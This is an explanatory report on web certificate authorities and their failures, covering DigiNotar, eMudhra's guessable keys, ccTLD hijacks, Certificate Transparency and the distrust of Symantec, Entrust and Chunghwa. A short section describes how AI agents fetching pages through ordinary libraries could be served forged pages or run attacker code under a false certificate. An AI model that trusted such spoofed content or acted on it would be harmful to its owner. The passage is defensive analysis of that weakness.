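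A shorter list also has a drawback, because each refusal matters more. Suppose each authority has a one in five chance of refusing a controversial publisher, again independently. With two authorities, the chance that both refuse is 4%. With ten, the chance that all refuse is about one in ten million. On these assumptions, the first few authorities provide most of a publisher's protection against being refused by all of them, while the risk of a security failure keeps growing almost in proportion to the length of the list.

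Refusals, however, are much less likely to be independent. Authorities in one country have to obey the same courts and sanctions, so ten of them might refuse the same publisher on the same day. A short list of authorities under different governments could protect that publisher better than a long list under one.

### Let's Encrypt and free certificates

For the web's first two decades, a site owner usually bought a certificate from a commercial authority, proved control of the address by answering an email or a phone call, and installed the certificate on the server by hand. The owner had to repeat the process before the certificate expired. This was a minor expense for a bank, but volunteer groups and personal bloggers had little reason to bother.

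Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority with backing from Mozilla and other organisations, opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing, and software on the web server does the work:

1. The software asks for a certificate for the site's address.
2. The authority replies with a random code.
3. The software places the code on the website or in the address's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses.
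4. The authority looks for the code, and issues the certificate if it finds it.
5. The software installs the certificate, and repeats the process before it expires.

The check can take less than a second. Forum rules now require authorities to run it from several places on the network, because attackers have fooled authorities by diverting internet traffic near a single location. The check establishes only who controls an address, so a scammer who registers one that looks like the newspaper's can get a free certificate just as quickly.

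Between 2015 and about 2020, the share of Chrome page visits that used HTTPS rose from less than half to nearly all. Free certificates were probably a large part of the reason, but browsers also began to label unencrypted sites as insecure. Hosting companies also started to set up certificates for their customers, so many small sites got HTTPS without their owners doing anything.

Counting page visits gives large sites more weight than small ones, though. When Grindal and colleagues tried a random million web addresses in January 2023, slightly more than half returned no certificate. Some of those pages had failed to load within ten seconds, so the true share without HTTPS was lower. Even so, the gap between this result and Chrome's figures suggests that HTTPS was less common on rarely visited pages.

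Automatic certificate renewal, once a convenience for website owners, is becoming necessary. When certificates last at most 47 days, a site will have to renew about eight times a year. From March 2027, Chrome will also require every authority on its list to offer automatic issuance for each type of website certificate. The owner of a small site with up-to-date hosting may never notice these changes, but one whose old server can't run the renewal software will have to renew certificates by hand more often.

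### A few issuers for most of the web

Several research groups have measured how many websites the largest certificate authorities serve. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), by Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, lists seven as the largest: Let's Encrypt, DigiCert, Sectigo, Google, Amazon, GlobalSign and GoDaddy.

| Date of data | What the researchers counted | Largest authorities | Source |
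|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Certificates on the public web | Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, about 75% together | Earlier analysis that Grindal and colleagues quote |
| January 2023 | 487,476 random web addresses with certificates | Let's Encrypt, 61% | Grindal and colleagues |
| May 2023 | The 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries | Seven authorities, 98% together | Akiwate and colleagues |
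| 2024 | About four million popular domains | Let's Encrypt, 52%; Google, 16%; DigiCert and Sectigo, 4.5% each | Tehrani and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Popular sites in the EU and five other large countries | Let's Encrypt, about 40%, with Google second | Azevedo and colleagues |

The samples differ too much to show whether Let's Encrypt's share is rising or falling, but the market is highly concentrated in all of them, including the one from before Let's Encrypt existed. Free certificates moved most of this already concentrated market from companies that sold certificates to a nonprofit and, increasingly, to a browser maker.

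Akiwate and colleagues also gave each country a concentration score by squaring each authority's share of websites and adding the results. An authority with half the websites adds 0.25 to the score, while one with a tenth adds 0.01. The average score was 0.20. The US Department of Justice, which uses almost the same measure in competition cases, treats anything above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

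Hosting companies probably account for much of this. Cloudflare, which serves a large share of the web, gets its customers' certificates from four of the seven big authorities, and many site owners never choose an authority themselves. Price is another likely reason, since a new authority can't undercut a free certificate. Grindal and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole commercial market was worth only $160 million in 2023, which is little incentive for a newcomer that must first spend years on audits and applications.

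Akiwate and colleagues argue that concentration isn't necessarily bad for security, because fewer authorities give attackers fewer targets. But the number of targets falls only if the trust lists shrink too. Their data included 38 other authorities, which together served about 2% of the websites, yet any of them on a browser's list could issue a certificate for any site. The web therefore had the security risk of a long list, even though most sites depended on a few authorities. Chrome's value test reduces that risk by removing roots that few people use, but it also leaves websites with fewer alternatives.

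Grindal and colleagues defend the browser makers' power partly by arguing that they take no part in the certificate market and so gain nothing by excluding an authority unfairly. That is not true of Google, whose own authority came second in the 2024 figures. Google's authority must meet the same published policy as its competitors, but Google also judges whether each competitor is valuable enough to remain trusted.

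A small publisher can now get a free certificate in seconds, which was impossible when Netscape drew up its first list. The certificate will probably come from one of a handful of organisations, often one that the publisher's hosting company chose.

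## How certificate authorities have failed

Authorities that browsers trust have vouched for impostors, or left others able to do so, for several reasons. Intruders have broken in, staff have run careless tests, faulty software has produced keys that anyone could guess, and attackers have falsified the records that authorities check.

### Break-ins at Comodo and DigiNotar

On 15 March 2011, an intruder used a stolen login to obtain nine certificates from Comodo. The login belonged to a partner company that checked applicants for Comodo, and Comodo's systems issued whatever the partner approved. The certificates covered addresses at Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla, including several login pages. Comodo reported that it noticed within hours, revoked all nine and saw only one of them on a live website. It traced the attack mainly to internet addresses in Iran. Browser makers also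 released updates blocking the nine certificates, because browsers at the time often accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the authority's revocation service.

The break-in at DigiNotar that summer did far more harm. An intruder entered the Dutch authority's network in June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated, found that the intruder had gained control of all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's certificate authorities, and counted at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one that covered every address ending in google.com. It also didn't tell the browser makers or the public about the break-in.

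Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from Iran. Fox-IT could estimate the scale because many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. In August, DigiNotar's server received these checks for the Google certificate from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, since an office may share one address and a phone may use several. Whoever ran the interception could have read these people's email and collected their passwords.

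The interception became public in late August, seven weeks after the first false certificate, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a question about a warning in Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of authorities allowed to certify Google's websites. Other browsers accepted the certificate. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so browser makers couldn't be sure of blocking every false certificate individually, and within days they removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The company had passed regular audits, but Fox-IT found outdated software on its public web servers and a weak password protecting its certificate systems.

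### Fina's test certificates

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that also runs a certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the numerical address of a free service from the US internet company Cloudflare. The service looks up website addresses, so it handles a record of the sites its users visit. Cloudflare had never asked Fina for a certificate, and nobody had broken into Fina. Fina explained that it had been testing its issuing process on its live system and that someone had entered the wrong address.

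Mainly Windows users were at risk, because Microsoft's trust list included Fina, while Apple's, Chrome's and Mozilla's didn't. To exploit the certificates, an attacker would have needed the matching secret keys and a way to divert traffic meant for Cloudflare. Fina said the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

All twelve certificates had been in public logs since Fina issued them, but nobody reported them for about eighteen months, until a contributor to a Mozilla mailing list did in September 2025. Cloudflare, which sells security services and monitors these logs itself, admitted that its alerts had failed. A small publisher is much less likely to monitor the logs at all.

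### eMudhra's guessable keys

eMudhra is an Indian authority whose roots were on the lists of Apple, Chrome, Microsoft and Mozilla. In April 2025 it created eight intermediate certificates, six for websites and two for software. Their keys were of the elliptic-curve type, in which the signing key is a single very large number. Software can easily compute the public key from the signing key. Working backwards is practically impossible if the signing key is a random choice from about 10<sup>115</sup> possibilities.

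All eight of eMudhra's signing keys were below 256, and one was the number 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes recovering all eight from the public certificates in less than a second on a laptop. An attacker with any of the six website keys could have issued a certificate for any website.

Anyone who looked closely at the certificates over those 17 months could have worked out the keys without stealing them, and as Helme points out, there is no way to know whether anyone did. After a theft, investigators can at least try to establish when it happened and who has a copy.

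According to the Japanese web developer Jxck (2026), in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか*, a bug in a script produced the weak keys, which were then used by mistake in place of properly made ones. The resulting certificates looked normal and passed every format check. Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, signed the same eight keys in May 2025. Authorities often sign one another's keys so that certificates from a newer root also work on older devices, but here the practice gave the weak keys a second route to a trusted root.

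On 17 October 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne reported the fault to eMudhra and the main root programs. As proof, Wayne used each of the eight keys to sign the message "We have a problem here". According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla's announcement of the incident, the report arrived at 20:06 UTC and Mozilla finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Other software took longer to block them.

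| Software | Protection against the weak keys |
|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | Blocked on 17 October |
| Apple devices, including Safari and Mail | Blocked on 19 October |
| Microsoft platforms | Blocked on 20 October |
| Python, Node.js, Go and Linux systems | Updates from about 19 October, which users or developers had to install |
| Command-line tools built into Macs | Update on 9 November |

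The dates for browsers and operating systems come from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident. The date for the Mac tools comes from *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), by the anoni.net community.

eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would withdraw from the global web certificate business. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports that the business brought in about 1% of the company's revenue, and that eMudhra blamed rising costs and compliance requirements as well as the attention from the incident. The company also said that it had revoked the affected intermediates within 14 hours of discovery and had never issued any website certificates from them.

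Its announcement left open whether eMudhra's other keys were safe. In its incident report of 10 November, eMudhra disclosed that it had made eight more intermediate keys at the same session in April 2025. All sixteen had passed through the memory of an ordinary program, outside the hardware that authorities use to protect their keys. The additional eight were not weak, and nobody knows of any misuse, but eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules for handling them. It had revoked their certificates on 7 November.

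Chrome also stopped trusting new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the weak keys. Chrome continued to trust certificates that were in public logs by the end of 16 November.

These decisions affected customers who had done nothing wrong. eMudhra moved one group of US customers, with about 30,800 certificates, from the root behind the weak keys to its remaining root, which then lost trust too. In November, InCommon, a certificate service for US universities, told its members to replace their eMudhra certificates with ones from another authority by the 16th. The anoni.net community infers that InCommon was that customer group. If so, some universities had to change issuers twice within about a month.

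### Why browsers were safer than other software

Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari accept a website certificate only if it comes with proof that it has been submitted to a public log. Someone using a weak eMudhra key to issue a certificate that these browsers would accept would therefore have had to submit it to a log, where anyone could see it. The logs contained no website certificates from the eight intermediates, so nobody can have used the keys to deceive these browsers at their normal settings.

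Logging would not have stopped every attack. An attacker could have logged a forged certificate and used it until someone noticed, which can take a long time, as the Fina case shows. But once browser makers knew about the keys, they could also respond quickly, because they send browsers lists of blocked certificates separately from ordinary updates. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so the block covered both eMudhra's and Sectigo's certificates for them, and that users didn't have to restart the browser.

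Most other software has neither protection. Helme names the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, and the programming tools Node.js and git. By default, programs like these read a trust list stored on the computer and do not check whether a certificate is in a public log or whether its authority has revoked it. eMudhra and Sectigo both revoked the eight intermediates, but this had no effect on software that does not check for revocation.

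Safari on a Mac was blocking the weak keys by 19 October, but Apple didn't fix the same computer's built-in versions of curl and git until three weeks later. Many desktop applications also have their own trust lists, as Jxck notes, so each developer has to release a new version and each user has to install it.

A program that has only a list of roots also cannot reject one bad intermediate without dropping the entire root. Mozilla removed the eMudhra root from the list that other software copies, and Jackson warned that some servers would become unavailable to users of that software until those servers changed certificates. Sectigo's signature could have made the choice harder, because blocking the second route the same way meant dropping a Sectigo root too. However, the widely copied version of Mozilla's list no longer included that root.

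### AI agents that fetch pages without a browser

AI agents that fetch web pages through ordinary Python or Node.js libraries probably had the same weakness. This is an inference from how the libraries work, not from tests of any agent. Whether an agent was exposed also depends on how its developer set it up. An agent that works inside Chrome has Chrome's protections, and a large AI company may fetch pages through its own servers with stricter checks.

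An attacker would also have had to intercept the agent's connection to the website, which is easier if the agent runs on a laptop using café Wi-Fi than if it runs in a data centre. The attacker could then have sent the agent a false page that appeared to come from the real address of, for example, a national health service. An agent restricted to a short list of reputable websites would have read that page, because both the address and the certificate would have passed its checks.

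Agents that write software may face a greater danger than those that only read. Helme points out that many programs install or update themselves by downloading code over a secure connection and running it without separately checking a signature. A coding agent that installed a program this way could have run an attacker's code on its owner's computer.

Some agents are likely to remain exposed for a long time because some software carries an outdated copy of Mozilla's trust list. A provenance gate could have the same weakness. If it only checks that a chain of certificates leads to a listed root, it will accept documents signed under a forged certificate even after the authority has revoked the intermediate certificate. The gate's developer therefore needs a way to block individual keys quickly, but whoever controls the block list can shut out a legitimate signer just as quickly.

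### Certificates obtained by hijacking national domains

Certificate authorities can follow every rule and still certify an impostor. In September 2026, attackers compromised the domain registries for Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how the attackers changed entries in the DNS directory and then applied for certificates. Authorities check that directory for proof that an applicant controls an address, so the attackers passed. Authorities now check from several places on the network, but this helps little when every place receives the same false entry.

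The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) identified twelve certificates for Google and YouTube addresses, which first appeared in public logs between 22 and 27 September. Let's Encrypt issued eleven, and ZeroSSL, a service run by Sectigo, issued one. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a higher count from the news site iTnews, which compared the logs with Chrome's block list and found 32 certificates for Google and other large organisations. That method would miss any certificate Chrome had not blocked, so the real number could be higher.

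Anyone who visited one of the affected addresses during a hijack could have reached an impostor's site over a connection that looked secure. Unlike in the eMudhra case, a rule requiring public logging would not have protected browser users at first, because the authorities had logged these certificates. But after Google blocked the certificates for its own addresses in Chrome, it used the logs to find and block those for other organisations.

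Revocation was slower. According to the times The Hacker News collected, the ZeroSSL certificate stayed valid for about 34 hours after it first appeared in a log. Five of the Let's Encrypt certificates lasted more than six and a half days. Google didn't announce the hijacks until 6 October.

Google had no reason to think the authorities had done anything wrong, and removing them from trust lists would have made little sense. Removing Let's Encrypt would have disrupted much of the web, and another authority running the same checks could have been deceived too. Google instead advised website owners to watch the logs and publish a DNS record naming the authorities they permit. This record can stop an attacker who has found a weakness in some other authority, but an attacker who controls the site's DNS entries can change it.

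This was probably not the first problem of its kind. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, keeps a list of certificates it refuses to accept. *Certificate Blocklist*, as the list is called, includes earlier certificates for Google's addresses in Togo and Sri Lanka.

Every address ending in .gh, .sl or .as was at risk during the hijacks, including those of local newspapers, banks and government offices. Google has staff who investigate suspicious certificates and can block them in its browser. But a newspaper in Accra would have to notice a suspicious certificate, then persuade a certificate authority or a browser maker to act. The same problem would arise if an AI registry accepted control of a web address as proof of a source's identity. An attacker could hijack the address for an hour, register a new signing key and keep using that key after the owner had regained control.

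### Valid signatures and outside discovery

No cryptographic check would have caught any of these faults. The false certificates from Comodo, DigiNotar and Fina had valid signatures, and so did the certificates obtained in the hijacks. Nobody has found a forged certificate made with eMudhra's keys, but Wayne's signed messages showed that such a certificate would also have had a valid signature.

| Case | What went wrong | Known false certificates | How it came to light |
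|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | A stolen login | 9 | Comodo noticed within hours |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder in the issuing systems | At least 531 | DigiNotar noticed after nine days but kept quiet; a Gmail user reported a warning about six weeks later |
| Fina, 2024–25 | Careless testing | 12 | A mailing-list contributor reported it after about 18 months |
| eMudhra, 2025–26 | Guessable signing keys | None | An outside researcher reported it after about 17 months |
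| National domains, 2026 | False DNS entries | 32, by one count | Google announced it two weeks after the first hijack |

Outsiders brought three of these five faults to public attention. Authorities may catch a larger share of their own mistakes than these cases show, since a fault that an authority finds and fixes early is less likely to become well known. The two faults that took longest to discover were made by an authority without any attacker, and perhaps they took so long because there was no victim to complain. In both cases the evidence was public for well over a year before anyone reported it.

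Outsiders could find these faults because they could examine the certificates and had a public place to report them. They would not automatically be able to do the same in a system of signed sources for AI. In Bondar's design, for example, a public log shows which authorities the root has certified, but each source's signed answers go to the agents that asked for them. If an intruder used a medical database's key to sign false answers for a few chosen agents, an outside researcher might have nothing to examine.

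## How browsers detect bad certificates and remove authorities

In 2011, nobody outside DigiNotar could look up which certificates it had issued, and the false one for Google was discovered only by chance. Browser makers now require authorities to publish the certificates they issue for websites, and have added other protections against faults that publication can't prevent. They can also remove a badly run authority without immediately breaking its customers' websites.

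### Public logs of certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) lets website owners see which certificates authorities have issued in their names. It consists of public logs that take new entries all the time, and in which outsiders can detect any change to an old one. Suppose the local newspaper asks for a new certificate:

1. The authority prepares a draft, called a precertificate, and submits it to several logs.
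2. Each log returns a signed receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp. The receipt records the time and commits the log to adding the entry within a fixed period, traditionally a day.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the newspaper.
4. When a reader visits the site, the browser checks the logs' signatures on the receipts. If they are missing, it shows a warning.

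Chrome made logging compulsory in 2018. Chrome and Safari both require a certificate to have receipts from at least two approved logs, as Tehrani and colleagues explain. Some certificates still went unlogged because their buyers didn't need them to work in browsers. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome has required authorities on its list to log every website precertificate before issuing the certificate. Chrome still checks for receipts only if the root is on its default list (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*), so a root that an employer installs on its staff's computers can issue certificates that never appear in a log.

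The browser checks the receipt, not the log. A dishonest log operator could therefore issue a receipt and leave the certificate out, or delete it later. To let outsiders catch this, logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. Take a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D:

- The log's software hashes each certificate, which gives a, b, c and d.
- It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
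- It hashes ab and cd together to get a single top hash, which the log signs and publishes.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only d and ab. The checker hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the signed top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes.

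If the operator swapped C for another certificate, c, cd and the top hash would all change. Anyone who had kept the old top hash could see that it no longer matched. When a fifth certificate, E, arrives, the software hashes it and combines the result with the old top hash to make the new top hash. Anyone who has the old top hash can therefore confirm that the first four certificates are still there and unchanged.

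An operator could still show one version of the log to the newspaper and another to everyone else. Observers can catch this only if they compare the top hashes they received. There are also few operators to choose from. Tehrani and colleagues found that 73% of certificates were in logs run by Google, about two-thirds in Cloudflare's and about half in DigiCert's.

A log can't stop anyone from using a false certificate, so website owners rely on monitors, programs that read new entries and send an alert when a certificate names their address. Sectigo also runs a free database that anyone can search. If the newspaper finds a certificate it never requested, it can ask the authority to revoke it. If nobody is watching, the certificate can stay in the public log unnoticed for eighteen months, as Fina's did. Tehrani and colleagues cite research that found attackers also read the logs, using new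 entries to choose targets.

### Limits on who may issue

Logs reveal a false certificate only after an authority has issued it. Certification Authority Authorization (CAA), the DNS record in which a website's owner names the authorities it permits, can prevent some false certificates from being issued. If the newspaper names only Let's Encrypt, every other authority has to refuse requests for a certificate for its web address. An empty entry forbids all authorities from issuing one. The owner can also give a contact address where authorities can report requests they have refused.

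Browsers ignore the record, so it offers no protection if an authority doesn't check it. In March 2025, Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecommunications company, issued certificates by mistake because its government certificate service had not fully checked these records.

Many records also restrict less than their owners may think. Among the domains that Tehrani and colleagues studied, Let's Encrypt appeared in about 87% of records but was the only permitted authority in about 18%. One permitted name, sectigo.com, covered 21 differently named authorities. The basic record also doesn't help if an attacker applies to an authority that the newspaper permits. In June 2026, the CA/Browser Forum updated its rules to cover an extension that lets an owner also specify which customer account may request a certificate.

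Checking from several network locations protects against a different attack, in which someone diverts internet traffic to pass an authority's check without touching the real site. Suppose an authority checks from six places around the world, and an attacker has diverted traffic from two of them. The other four reach the real site and don't find the authority's code there, so the authority refuses to issue the certificate. To succeed, the attacker would have to divert traffic in most of the world at once, which is harder and more conspicuous. These checks don't protect against false DNS entries like those in the September 2026 hijacks.

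### Blocklists and shorter lifetimes

When someone finds a false certificate, the authority is supposed to revoke it, but browsers can't reliably find out that it has been revoked. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the current timetable for certificate lifetimes, lists the reasons. A page that loads material from many addresses may need dozens of revocation checks with authorities, and some will be slow or fail. The checks also raise privacy concerns because they can show an authority which sites a person visits. And authorities often revoke certificates late or not at all.

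Browser makers therefore send out their own blocklists. Firefox and Chrome used theirs to block eMudhra's weak keys on the day of the report. Chrome's list is mainly for emergencies and leaves out most ordinary revocations. The Forum chose to address those by making certificates expire sooner.

| Date of issue | Maximum life | Average time left if a thief steals the key at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
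| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

The dates are from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), and the last column is half the maximum life. Authorities must also check more often who controls an address. They can now rely on an earlier check for 200 days, as the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July, but from March 2029 the limit will be ten days.

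Apple proposed the change. Twenty-five authorities voted for it, five abstained and none voted against. All four participating browser makers supported it. One reason was that the facts in a certificate go out of date. If the newspaper sells its web address in January, it may still hold a certificate in December that would let it impersonate the new owner.

Another reason was that the web sometimes has to replace a type of key quickly. On 3 December 2026, Chrome announced that it would drop authority keys of the P-256 type 102 days later. An affected certificate issued that day could run until 21 June 2027 under the current limit, so its owner has to replace it early. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired by 19 January, before the change took effect.

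Short lifetimes don't help much against a quick attack, because an impostor may need a certificate for only a few hours. They also make publishers more dependent on their authorities. A newspaper whose authority refused to renew a 398-day certificate could have up to a year to find another authority, but with a 47-day certificate it will have a few weeks at most. The shorter deadline matters little while free alternatives are available, but much more if several authorities refuse the same publisher at once.

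### Key pinning, a reform that browsers withdrew

The built-in list that let Chrome catch the DigiNotar certificate was an early form of key pinning. From about 2015, Chrome and Firefox offered a version of this protection to every website. A site could specify which keys browsers should expect and how long to remember them. If an impostor later got a certificate from another authority, returning visitors' browsers would reject it.

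But an honest mistake had the same effect as an attack. If the newspaper pinned its keys for 60 days and then lost them, its regular readers could lose access for up to 60 days, and it could not cancel the instruction in their browsers. An intruder who controlled the site for an hour could pin their own keys and demand a ransom. Few sites took the risk. Chrome removed the feature around 2019, and Firefox did so soon afterwards.

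Some apps and devices still pin certificates. DigiCert advises against it because roots and intermediates now change regularly, which may break a pinned program. Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, gives the same advice for Mozilla and adds that any program that must pin should stop automatically when its trust list gets old. Pinning would have made publishers less dependent on the weakest authority on the list, but it left them with nobody to help when they made an error.

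### Four authorities that lost Chrome's trust

Blocklists and expiry dates deal with individual certificates and keys. If an authority is unreliable in general, a browser maker can stop trusting it. DigiNotar and eMudhra lost that trust after serious security failures. Symantec, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock lost it mainly because Google thought they broke the rules too often and responded badly when others pointed this out.

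Symantec was one of the largest authorities in the world. Its brands included GeoTrust, Thawte and VeriSign, which had supplied Netscape's first certificates. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. More unrequested certificates came to light in January 2017 (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). Google also complained that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight (gHacks, *Google*).

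HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) reports more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates, but Symantec said at the time that the true number was 127. The larger figure probably includes many certificates whose checks Google could no longer rely on, whether or not impostors held them.

Google proposed penalties for Symantec in March 2017 and, after months of public debate, settled on a plan at the end of July. *Official* (2017), from the blog of the certificate seller The SSL Store, describes the plan as an agreement with Symantec, while Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* presents the removal as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec then sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Symantec's old systems after 1 December 2017 and stopped trusting existing ones in two stages during 2018. Website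 owners who had done nothing wrong had to replace certificates that had not yet expired.

Google published a much more detailed list of complaints about Entrust, a US company. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) describes nine kinds of failure and links to 36 examples. The failures included deliberate violations of the Forum's rules, late and incomplete incident reports, and promises that Entrust hadn't kept. Entrust had offered an improvement plan and then a revised one, but Google found both too similar to earlier promises. On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and it later postponed the start date to 12 November. Sectigo has since taken over Entrust's website certificate business, and in April 2026 Mozilla stopped trusting two of the old Entrust roots for websites.

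On 30 May 2025, Google announced that it would remove Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, a Hungarian authority. Its notice, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), cites "a pattern of compliance failures" and unkept commitments but gives no examples. An inquiry by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, later gave details of Chunghwa's failures. In March 2024, Chunghwa found that 6,450 government website certificates had an error in the field that states what a certificate is for. In May it found that 12,911 used a wrong identifier. The Forum's rules gave it five days to revoke them, but it took until 13 May to revoke the first group and until 28 June to revoke the second.

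Neither error gave a certificate to an impostor. Officials at Taiwan's digital ministry told the inquiry that more than 6,000 government websites had to install new certificates themselves, which they couldn't do in five days. Chunghwa also warned that immediate revocation might disrupt airport monitoring systems. People discussing the case on Mozilla's public bug tracker pointed out that Chunghwa's policy forbade using the certificates for air traffic systems, and one commenter argued that an organization unable to revoke certificates on time was unfit to be a certificate authority.

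An authority has to carry out the same mass replacement if someone steals its keys, and a delay of weeks would then be dangerous. That is a reason to be strict even about a formatting error, though it can seem harsh. The Control Yuan accepted that the rules allow no exceptions. It blamed the ministry as well as Chunghwa, because neither had planned for a large revocation.

Chunghwa said that it had been slow to adjust some procedures to Chrome's requirements, that nobody had stolen its keys, and that it now complied in full. Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025) reports that Google still went ahead with distrusting the company's newer certificates. Safari and Edge continued to trust the company. Firefox was changing its settings for an old Chunghwa root at about the same time, but Jing and Chan's *Firefox agrees trust transition for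 Chunghwa Telecom eCAs* disputes social media claims that Firefox had gradually distrusted the company.

A critic quoted in Mozilla Bugzilla's *NETLOCK* said that Netlock had been late with a revocation and had left policy documents years out of date in the browser makers' shared database. Netlock replied there that it had updated the documents. After Google's decision, NETLOCK (2025) told customers that it acknowledged the change and was working to regain trust.

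| | Symantec | Entrust | Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Unrequested certificates and poor oversight of partners | Repeated violations and broken promises | Repeated violations and broken promises |
| Who decided | Google, with other browser makers following | Google, with a separate decision by Mozilla | Google |
| Notice before new certificates lost trust | Under three months from the final timetable | Four and a half months | Two months |
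| Existing certificates | Lost trust in stages during 2018 | Remained valid until they expired | Remained valid until they expired |
| Authority's reply | Disputed the scale, then sold the business | Offered two improvement plans before the decision | Chunghwa said it now complied; Netlock accepted the decision |

### Distrusting only new certificates

Removing a large authority all at once would break so many websites that users might blame the browser or stop using it. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, but Symantec's customers had about a year from the final timetable before browsers stopped trusting the last certificates. Even so, many were slow to act, and in April 2018 Google was still warning website owners, in *Distrust of the Symantec PKI*, that their sites would break.

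Google used a gentler method with Entrust. Chrome checks the date of the earliest log receipt in a certificate. It accepts the certificate until it expires if that date is before the cut-off, and shows a warning otherwise. Website owners therefore don't have to change authorities until their certificates are due for renewal.

The method depends on Certificate Transparency because an authority can write any date in its own certificates. Authorities had backdated certificates several times to get around new rules, according to a proposal to the CA/Browser Forum (2019). An authority would need help from the log operators to backdate a log receipt.

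The cut-off gave Chunghwa's customers time to prepare, so few visitors to Taiwanese government sites probably noticed anything. *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26* (Jing and Chen, 2025) reports that by 25 July Chunghwa had reissued the certificates of every customer that agreed, each valid for up to a year. From the end of September, Chunghwa sold certificates from another authority, GlobalSign, which carried out all the checks and held the keys (Vermote, *Notification of GlobalSign providing reselling services to Chunghwa Telecom*).

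A cut-off date suits an authority that is badly managed but whose existing certificates are probably sound. It isn't enough when somebody may already hold false certificates, so Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys first and set a cut-off date for its other root later.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will also give sites less time to switch authorities after a cut-off date. Chunghwa's customers could get certificates that lasted a year beyond the cut-off, but from 2029 they would have 47 days at most. Let's Encrypt would be difficult to remove even with a cut-off date. Its certificates already last no more than 90 days, so about half of the web's popular sites would need a new authority within three months.

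A cut-off date does less damage, so a browser maker can more easily decide to remove an authority. That is good for security if the authority deserves to be removed, and makes a fair decision more important.

### How fair the process is

Authorities have to report their failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker and answer questions there, which creates a public record of each authority's conduct, often over years. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, an Unmitigated Risk blog post defending the removal of Chunghwa and Netlock, argues that a single incident rarely leads to removal, and that authorities lose trust because they misidentify the causes of their mistakes, repeat those mistakes and then fail to make the improvements they promised.

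The Entrust case fits this account well. Google gave specific reasons, considered two plans and left open the possibility of trusting Entrust again. Public debate also affected the plan for Symantec, although Symantec's size probably gave it more bargaining power than a small authority would have.

The process was weaker in 2025. A security specialist quoted by Information Security Buzz contrasted Google's brief notice about Chunghwa with Mozilla's detailed explanation of its Entrust decision, but expected that Google would prove to have acted in the public interest. The Control Yuan noted that Google had cited no specific rule that Chunghwa had broken, and had to ask Chunghwa and the ministry for a list of violations. It also found that Google had told Chunghwa on 18 January 2025, more than four months before the public announcement, that it could not approve Chunghwa's certificates for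 government websites. The ministry used that time to arrange a second supplier for NT$83 million over two years, though it says it had already planned to do so. Chunghwa's smaller customers may have had only the two months' public notice.

Independent audits didn't replace Google's judgement either. In the October 2023 annual audit of Taiwan's government certificates, auditors raised no concern about compliance with the Forum's rules. The late revocations appeared in the next audit, months after people had identified them in the public discussion.

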